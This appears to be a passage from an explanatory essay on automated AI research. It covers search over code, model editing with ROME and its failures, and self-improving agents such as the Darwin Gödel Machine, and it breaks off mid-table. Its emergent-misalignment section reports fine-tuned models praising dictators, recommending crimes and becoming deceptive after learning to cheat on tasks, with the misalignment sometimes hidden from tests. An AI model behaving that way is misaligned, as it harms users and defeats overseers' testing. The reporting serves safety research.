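Google DeepMind took similar care with AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers. The developers scored candidate rules in a simulator, checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then measured its performance in the data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

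AlphaEvolve also made a routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time.

### How good agents are at searching

Anthropic gives each of its new models the same optimization task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

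These figures are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models because, as Anthropic points out, the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Karpathy's code had much less. Comparing the models is more informative. Both had the same task and checks, so the later model was probably much better at deciding what to try and at making it work.

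Agents still run out of good ideas sooner than people do. According to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, agents outperform people when the budget for a research task is small but fall behind when it is large. Returns to further spending diminish faster for agents than for people. One possible reason, among several, is that any search by small steps can get stuck.

### What one change at a time cannot find

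Suppose the billing program can store orders in a full or compact format, and the invoice code can be written to read either one. If the storage format differs from the one the invoice code reads, the program has to convert every order. The table shows how many thousand invoices the program can produce per minute.

| | Invoice code reads full format | Invoice code reads compact format |
|---|---|---|
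| **Storage uses full format** | 5 | 4 |
| **Storage uses compact format** | 4 | 9 |

The program starts at a speed of 5. Changing only the storage lowers the speed to 4, and so does changing only the invoice code. Making both changes raises it to 9, but a loop that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject each change and never test them together. The starting point is a *local optimum*, which means that no single change improves it, although a better combination exists.

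Trying two changes at once would solve this, but the number of trials grows quickly. With 20 such switches there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At 12 trials an hour, the pairs would take 16 hours. Trying all 1,048,576 combinations would take ten years.

Knowing how the parts connect solves this with less work. A programmer who knows that the invoice code reads what the storage module writes would change both formats together, and so might an agent that had read the code. Another solution is for the search to keep some versions that aren't currently the best. AlphaEvolve maintains a varied collection of programs, so it could later build on one that scored 4, but it also spends time on many programs that never lead to an improvement.

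The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the *NK model* in the 1980s to study how interactions affect this kind of search. The model has *N* parts with two possible settings each. Each part's contribution to the score depends on its own setting and those of *K* other parts. A computer draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of those settings, and the score is the average of the parts' contributions. The search changes one part at a time and keeps any change that raises the score.

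If *K* is 0, every part has a better setting that doesn't depend on the others, so the search always reaches the best combination. If *K* is *N* − 1, each part depends on all the others, so changing one part replaces every contribution with a new random number. A combination is a local optimum if it scores higher than all *N* combinations that differ from it by one change. Each of these *N* + 1 combinations is equally likely to score highest, so the chance that a given combination is a local optimum is 1/(*N* + 1), and the expected number of local optima is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1).

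| Number of parts | Possible combinations | Local optima with no interaction | Expected local optima if every part affects every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 49,932 |

Only one of the 49,932 local optima is the best combination, and a search from a random starting point will usually stop at one of the others after a few improvements. Between the two extremes, the number of local optima generally rises with *K*.

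It also matters which parts interact. If the 20 parts form four groups of five, with interactions only inside each group, someone who knows the groups can try all 32 combinations in each and find the best overall result in 128 trials. The faulty safe helped Simon's burglar in the same way. Real systems are usually easier to improve than the model suggests, because their designers chose parts that work together and similar versions tend to have similar scores. The model therefore poorly predicts how many local optima a particular program has, but it explains why trial and error works so much better when coupling is weak.

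### Whether separate gains add up

When two changes don't interact, their effects multiply. In an example from *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (Vermeer, 2023), one change raises a website's sales rate by 5 percent and another by 10 percent. Together they should raise it by 15.5 percent, because 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155.

Autoresearch doesn't have to assume that separate gains add up, because it tests each change on top of the ones it has already kept. The assumption would matter if many agents searched in parallel, as Karpathy would like. Two agents might each gain 5 percent by relieving the same memory shortage in different ways, and using both changes might gain no more than using one.

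Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether improvements in language model training combine fully. They used *ablation*, which means removing one component at a time from a finished system to see how much worse it gets. They replaced individual components of a small modern *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, with older versions and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same score.

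Multiplying the separate results for four components suggested that the modern versions together made training 3.55 times as efficient. When the researchers replaced all four at once, the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9. The exact shortfall is uncertain, since another way of reading the same experiments gives 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9, but all of these figures are below the predictions.

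Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing else in the modern car fits it. Someone who tested it there would overestimate how much engines have improved.

The same thing happens with the two storage formats. The version with both changes scores 9, and undoing either one lowers the score to 4, so each change appears to make the program 2.25 times as fast. Multiplying these gives about 5 times, but the two changes together only raised the score from 5 to 9, which is 1.8 times. Someone who had started from 5 and tried each change alone would have thought both were harmful, because each would have lowered the score to 4. When changes interact, ablation can therefore overestimate the same changes that one-at-a-time trial underestimates, so the combined gain has to be measured directly.

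Overall progress in AI has nevertheless been fast. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading for a period of "compounding efficiency gains".

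These claims are compatible with the ablation results. Estimates of total progress come from comparing complete models, so they already include any losses from overlap. Gains can build on each other from year to year even if each new model benefits much less than one would expect from the separate experiments. But a company whose agents report fifty separate improvements can't multiply those gains together to predict how good its next model will be.

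Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents do well. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. These changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the researchers could explain, counting every doubling equally. The switch to transformers replaced much of the network's design at once, which a loop that adjusts one setting at a time would be unlikely to do.

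Their analysis leaves out several important sources of progress, including reinforcement learning, and they did not test better training data themselves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, a long series of small improvements to the data could have mattered more than the ablation experiments suggest.

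### When small trials mislead about large systems

Trials that need little compute usually use small models, but the value of a change can depend on the model's size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew from about 8-fold in their smallest comparisons to 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. Their estimates for larger scales are less certain because the biggest model they trained had only 29 million weights. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier found little sign in published results that the value of improvements in training methods depends on scale.

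A search on small models could easily discard a change that helps much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A noisy five-minute trial might miss the smaller gain, and then nobody would discover the larger one.

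Small trials have misled researchers about how to train large models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model bigger and training it on more text. They recommended too little text for large models, partly because their experiments used small ones. Other researchers published a better recipe in 2022. The two recipes perform similarly in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at the scale of 2023's models, the earlier one would need 3.7 times as much computing for the same result.

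Karpathy proposes trying ideas on small models and promoting the most promising to larger and larger ones. This would filter out false gains and improvements that fade with size, but it would miss good ideas that fail in the first round. Testing each idea at two or three small sizes would help. If a change makes a tiny model 1 percent worse, a model ten times larger no worse, and one a hundred times larger 1 percent better, it deserves another trial.

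Anthropic had difficulty with transfer in an experiment on AI safety research. It asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Results were expected to fall between the weaker model's own performance and that of the stronger model after training on correct answers. If these had been 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the actual gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

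The agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models Anthropic offers to customers. The agents may have found methods that suited the particular models and data they were using, or that work only at a small scale. The search cost $18,000, so Anthropic could afford to repeat it on several other sets of models. A method that worked on all of them would be a better candidate for an expensive trial at full size.

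## Changing part of a trained neural network

Autoresearch rewrites the program that trains a model, and training then sets the weights. It doesn't find and correct the weights that cause a particular fault in a finished model, as the programmer would correct a faulty function. Whether anyone can do that depends on whether a trained network has parts in the same sense as the billing program.

Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network some text, compares the network's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction. It then adjusts all the weights a little and repeats the process on new text, a vast number of times. Engineers choose how many layers the network has and how they connect, but they don't choose what any weight is for. Nothing in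 the procedure favors storing different subjects, such as tax law and French grammar, in different parts of the network.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network, but he thinks its overall behavior can't be described in a way people can fully understand. He calls large training runs experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," he writes, meaning a theory of how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. Without one, nobody can calculate in advance how far the effects of changing a network will spread.

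*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, states that changing anything in a machine learning system changes everything. Suppose a spam filter weighs the sender's address and the number of links in an email. If the addresses become unreliable and engineers retrain the filter, it will rely more on links, although nothing about the links has changed. Taken literally, the rule means that no change is purely local, but the effects elsewhere may be too small to alter any answer, in which case they do no harm.

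### Many functions in the same numbers

A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction instead of its own unit, with the directions 120 degrees apart like three spokes of a wheel. At least two of these directions use both units. Increasing one concept by 1 lowers the readings for the other two by 0.5, because the directions overlap by that amount. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It works well enough when the concepts rarely occur together.

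Bigger networks have room for more nearly perpendicular directions. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B represents each word at each layer with 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 in magnitude. A network may therefore come close to Simon's near-decomposability along its directions even when every unit serves many functions.

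Finding those directions takes work. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features for one layer of GPT-4o. Such features are unlabeled, and related ones can overlap much more than random directions do.

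### Rewriting a single fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents ROME, the best-known attempt to edit one part of a language model. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and someone wants it to answer "Paris".

The first step is to find where the model recalls the fact. The researchers run the model normally and record its internal activity. They run it again with the numbers for "Space Needle" scrambled, so that it no longer predicts "Seattle". Then they repeat the scrambled run but restore the recorded activity at one word and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that spot carried information about the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring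 the activity at a single spot in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The *feed-forward* part of the layers, which processes each word separately, seemed to account for most of the effect there.

The second step treats one feed-forward weight matrix, *W*, as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying it by *W* gives a value, another list that carries facts about the subject. To get the Space Needle's key, the researchers average the network's activity over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". They then search for a new value *v* that makes the network answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".

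The last step computes the change to the weights:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to their values as small as possible.

An invented example with two-number keys shows why *C* matters. The value is a single score, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris, and *W* starts as (1, 0.5). The simple edit leaves *C* out, while the careful edit builds it from the keys for the Space Needle and Pike Place Market.

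| Place | Key | Score before | After simple edit | After careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| A third place | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The simple edit also changes the market's location to Paris, because the market's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. The careful edit preserves the market's location but changes the score of a third place not included in *C*. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to protect other facts, but the matrix also holds many more of them.

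In a test with 7,500 false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time after a ROME edit, and 96.4 percent of the time when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before any edit. Further training of a single layer inserted the new facts just as reliably but lowered the result for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. A weight edit can therefore be fairly local, but it can also be too narrow. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that requires a second edit.

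### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

ROME looks like a good example of knowledge of the part, because the researchers located a mechanism, worked out how it operates and then changed it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating the mechanism mattered for editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they compared how strongly the tracing method pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked.

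At ROME's usual layer, edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Editing layer 6 worked for almost every fact, including those that tracing placed elsewhere. Someone could have found that layer by testing edits at each one.

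Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in other layers. The two-cent correction in the invoice code similarly hid the tax module's error without fixing it.

Tracing did help in a coarser way by drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, because ROME works better when it edits the network's response at that point. For the facts in these experiments, good tests were more useful than detailed knowledge of the mechanism. But the experiments covered simple facts in two older models, so such knowledge may matter more for other kinds of change.

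### Edited facts in ordinary use

When an edit gives a language model a new fact, the model's answers about related facts should change too. If the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, it is also in France, and visitors pay for their tickets in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports that the leading editing methods often failed to make these related changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), success falls as a question requires more steps of reasoning. *ChainEdit* (2025) explores one remedy, which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts.

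Edits can also change logically unrelated facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to facts lying close together inside the model, and notes that the model groups facts differently from people. A tester who checked every other landmark in Seattle could therefore miss the changed fact.

The published success rates were also too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, one edit at a time, and then scored the new answers in two ways. In the usual test, the model predicts each word after being given the correct words before it. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model has to produce "Coppola" only after it has been given "Horacio". The test also stops at the end of the correct answer, so the model can't add anything wrong. In the realistic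 test, the model writes the whole answer itself. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Method | How it changes the model | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Trains selected weights further | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Edits one layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Spreads a similar edit over several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | Uses a helper network to predict the change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
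| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Adds a separate memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |

Single edits had few side effects. The main problem was that the new fact often failed to hold. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found that the success rate of MEMIT edits fell from about 91 to 46 percent when the preceding text mentioned the old answer. An edit that overrides the old fact without removing it would produce this result. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions and concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts. A model that completes both "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris" has learned to connect two names, but not that one is the location of the other.

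Models that reason before answering can reject an edit. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model that was given a photograph of the Central Library at UNAM, Mexico's national university, along with an edit that identified the building as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored nearly perfectly on the usual test, but when the model reasoned freely, it recognized the real building and dismissed the edited fact.

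Editing also becomes less reliable as edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues found that average success dropped to about 10 percent when they made 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how a model first loses earlier edits gradually, then suddenly loses almost everything, including its ability to perform other tasks. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to repeated edits, which gradually distort a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that general abilities depend on.

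Damage concentrated in this way adds up much faster than scattered damage. A thousand edits that each shifted a matrix by 0.1 percent would shift it by about 3 percent in total if their directions were random, but by 100 percent if they all pushed the same way. A method proposed in the same work on collapse filters out the part of each edit that disturbs the dominant directions, and it preserved general abilities much better over long series of edits. Testing after each edit might not have been enough, because each step could look harmless.

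### When narrow training changes everything

Most developers change a finished model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised dictators and recommended crimes.

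The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 percent on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests described as educational. The educational version used nearly the same code, so the code alone can't have caused the effect.

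Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared when training gave the model a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. Mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure.

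Most of these experiments used examples that another model had written for the purpose. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but training them on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did cause it. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks and became more deceptive, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. These results make it hard to say how often ordinary training would cause the problem by accident.

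### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Suppose a reader thinks 1 percent of programmers are malicious, that these write insecure code 90 percent of the time, and that all others do so 5 percent of the time. After one insecure program, the reader should put the chance that its author is malicious at 15 percent, after two at 77 percent, and after three at 98 percent. The reader would then expect the author to behave badly in other ways too. But if a teacher had asked for insecure examples, an honest programmer would be just as likely to write them, and the estimate would stay at 1 percent. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the analogy accounts for why bad behavior spreads beyond the training task,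 and why it doesn't when the insecure code is requested for teaching.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for it by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the activity of the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers.

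Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its activity gave a small set of directions that were similar for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. But blocking the directions Nadaf had found also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of being a reckless character, in which case nobody can separate the two.

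The evidence is mixed. When Nadaf fine-tuned that model, the educational version of the insecure code, which served as the control, produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original, so the contrast that had made the phenomenon so striking did not appear. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect so sensitive to minor properties of the training data that some of it may be an artifact of how researchers build datasets.

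In the broadest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers. Those models barely changed, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the misalignment. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviors had become worse. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation unsettled, partly because each proposed account rests on different models and data.

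### Keeping a change contained

Developers can protect a network by keeping its weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, beside them. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so developers can undo a bad change. But an adapter doesn't keep the change local while it is in use. Domingues and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a single *rank-one* adapter, about the simplest change to a weight matrix, caused emergent misalignment. ROME's edit of one fact is also rank-one, so the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to how far its effects will reach.

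The added memories in WISE and GRACE were meant to avoid this by affecting only the relevant questions, but they did worst in the realistic test. Models that used them often gave the right answer and then added something false.

*Steering* changes the network's activity while it runs, by adding or removing a direction, and operators can switch it off at any time. Vetter and colleagues raised the misalignment of normal models to as much as 62 percent by steering single features, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. Removing Nadaf's directions from an already misaligned model was less effective, eliminating only about 36 percent of the misalignment. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, perhaps because training compensated for the push.

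More training can also repair the damage. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers with only about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5 percent of them, but a model trained on that advice was then more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the wider misbehavior without reversing the original change. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests, but prompts resembling the original training data still brought it out.

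A more ambitious approach is to train networks to have separable parts from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a small model's weights to stay at zero. Each unit then had few connections, so the researchers could trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model with the same abilities, which makes the method impractical for leading models.

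*Gradient routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a less drastic method. Developers decide which weights each kind of training data may change, so they can later remove most of a particular ability by deleting one region of the network. They must choose the abilities and label the data before training, so the method, like Parnas's information hiding, helps mainly with changes the designers foresaw.

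### Finding out how far a change has spread

Changes to single facts are the most likely to stay local, if only a few are made. They tend to spread too little and don't have all the consequences they should. Training a model to behave differently, even on one narrow subject, can spread much too far. Many useful changes, such as teaching a model a company's writing style, fall between these two, and nobody can yet tell from the weights alone how far one of them will spread.

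A developer therefore has to test the whole model before and after the change, including on subjects that seem unrelated to the change. Eight questions are far too few, because if a change makes one answer in a thousand harmful, the developer needs about 3,000 independent answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and ten answers to each open-ended question. They also checked that the models hadn't simply become less competent, which can look like misalignment. The model should answer in its own words, and some prompts should resemble the training data, since hidden misbehavior is most likely to show there. Comparing the model with a second one fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same questions shows which effects come from fine-tuning in general.

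Some knowledge of the network's insides can make this testing more efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so testers could start with the questions most at risk. Internal signals can also appear before harmful answers do. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. They knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misbehavior associated with it. To detect a new kind of damage, a developer would have to examine many changed features and guess which ones matter.

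## AI systems that improve their own parts

Most AI systems that improve themselves edit their scaffold, the code and prompts around the model, rather than the model's weights, because the effects of changing weights are hard to predict. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo, but weight changes can build an improvement into the model itself, where it helps with many kinds of task. A system can also change the next model's weights indirectly by editing the code that trains it, as autoresearch does.

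These systems also differ in what they accept as a reason to keep a change, and each reason requires a different kind of knowledge.

| Reason to keep a change | What the system needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that it helps | A formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal | Gödel machine |
| A better test score | A trustworthy test, but no explanation of why the change works | Darwin Gödel Machine |
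| A reading of the new code | Knowledge of the changed parts and their connections | ELITE |

AI systems that improve their own parts most often judge a change by testing it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improvement systems from 2022 to August 2026, excluding proposals that never measured an improvement. In 31 of them, a machine could check the results against something definite, such as software tests or an answer key. The other 14 relied on a looser signal, such as a reward from the system's environment.

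A person can also be the evaluator. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to Ren and colleagues, the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### Keeping only proven changes

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

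The machine starts with a method of doing its task, which may be poor, and a *proof searcher*. The searcher's proofs begin from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and the goal. The goal is a *utility function*, *u*, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The axioms can describe the code completely for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

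The searcher runs short programs that each try to build a proof. They can add only axioms and valid inferences, so a false step never gets in. The search succeeds when one of them proves a statement of this form about a particular rewrite:

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present code)

The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

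The right-hand side includes the value of later rewrites, because the present code would go on searching. Suppose switching now would bring an expected reward of 100. The present code would earn 90 if it never found another rewrite, but it has an even chance of soon finding one that would bring the total to 130. Keeping it is therefore worth 110, and the machine won't switch. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for a later alternative.

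The theorem is only as good as the axioms and the goal. If the axioms misdescribe the machine's surroundings, the machine can correctly deduce from them that a harmful rewrite is useful. But a proof doesn't have to trace everything the machine will ever do. To justify replacing a subroutine with one that runs twice as fast, it may be enough to show that the time saved outweighs the time spent switching. Even a Gödel machine can therefore improve a part by reasoning mostly about that part, once its axioms connect the part to the goal.

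Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, partly because the search would take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-building programs, giving more to shorter ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search could take about 10^23 steps, or more than 3,000 years at a trillion steps per second. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher is slower than the best proof-building program by no more than a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10^20. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof justifying the replacement.

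The axioms are an even bigger difficulty. A tool that runs tests might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's model was trained, and nobody can write down axioms that imply whether it would help. A Gödel machine may use observations and probability theory in its proofs, so it could run a trial and reason from the result, but it would still have to prove what the result implies for the rest of its lifetime.

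Gödel's work also implies that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Schmidhuber answers that people couldn't do much about those either. But programmers routinely keep changes that they have tested but never proved useful.

### Keeping changes that pass a test

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. It keeps every working version of this agent in an archive, which it adds to in rounds.

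In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive. Every agent has some chance of being chosen, but the system favors those with high scores and few working children. Roughly, it divides each agent's score by one plus its number of working children. Under this simplified rule, an agent that solves 40 percent of its tasks and has three working children would get a weight of 10. One that solves 30 percent and has none would get a weight of 30, making it three times as likely to be chosen.

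The parent then looks through the records of its attempts at the benchmark, a set of coding tasks, and proposes a feature that might have helped. It writes the feature into a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

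After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. That score overstates its ability, as expected, because the search selected the agent by its results on those tasks. The SWE-bench score is probably a little high too, because it also comes from tasks used in the search.

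The successful changes were ones a programmer might have made. Later versions of the agent could view specific lines and replace specific pieces of text, instead of only whole files as the original did. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. To find these changes, the agent had to read its own code and records of its failures, but it needed no knowledge of how its language model worked internally.

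Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to see what the system needed. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is evidence that the improved agents in the full system were also better at making improvements. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one bad edit made the next improvement harder to reach. With the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

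The new scaffold also improved the scores of other models, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0 percent with the original scaffold to 59.5 percent with the new one, while the score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose only from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The scaffold can be moved between models, but it still interacts with each one, so nobody could have calculated the gain with one model from the gain with another.

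The system could not change the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for the archive or how it chose parents. It also depended on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing itself. This holds for coding, because both tasks are programming, but for few other subjects.

### Letting the system change more

Several other systems use the same kind of loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two of them, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, both from 2025.

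| System | What it can change | What it builds on next |
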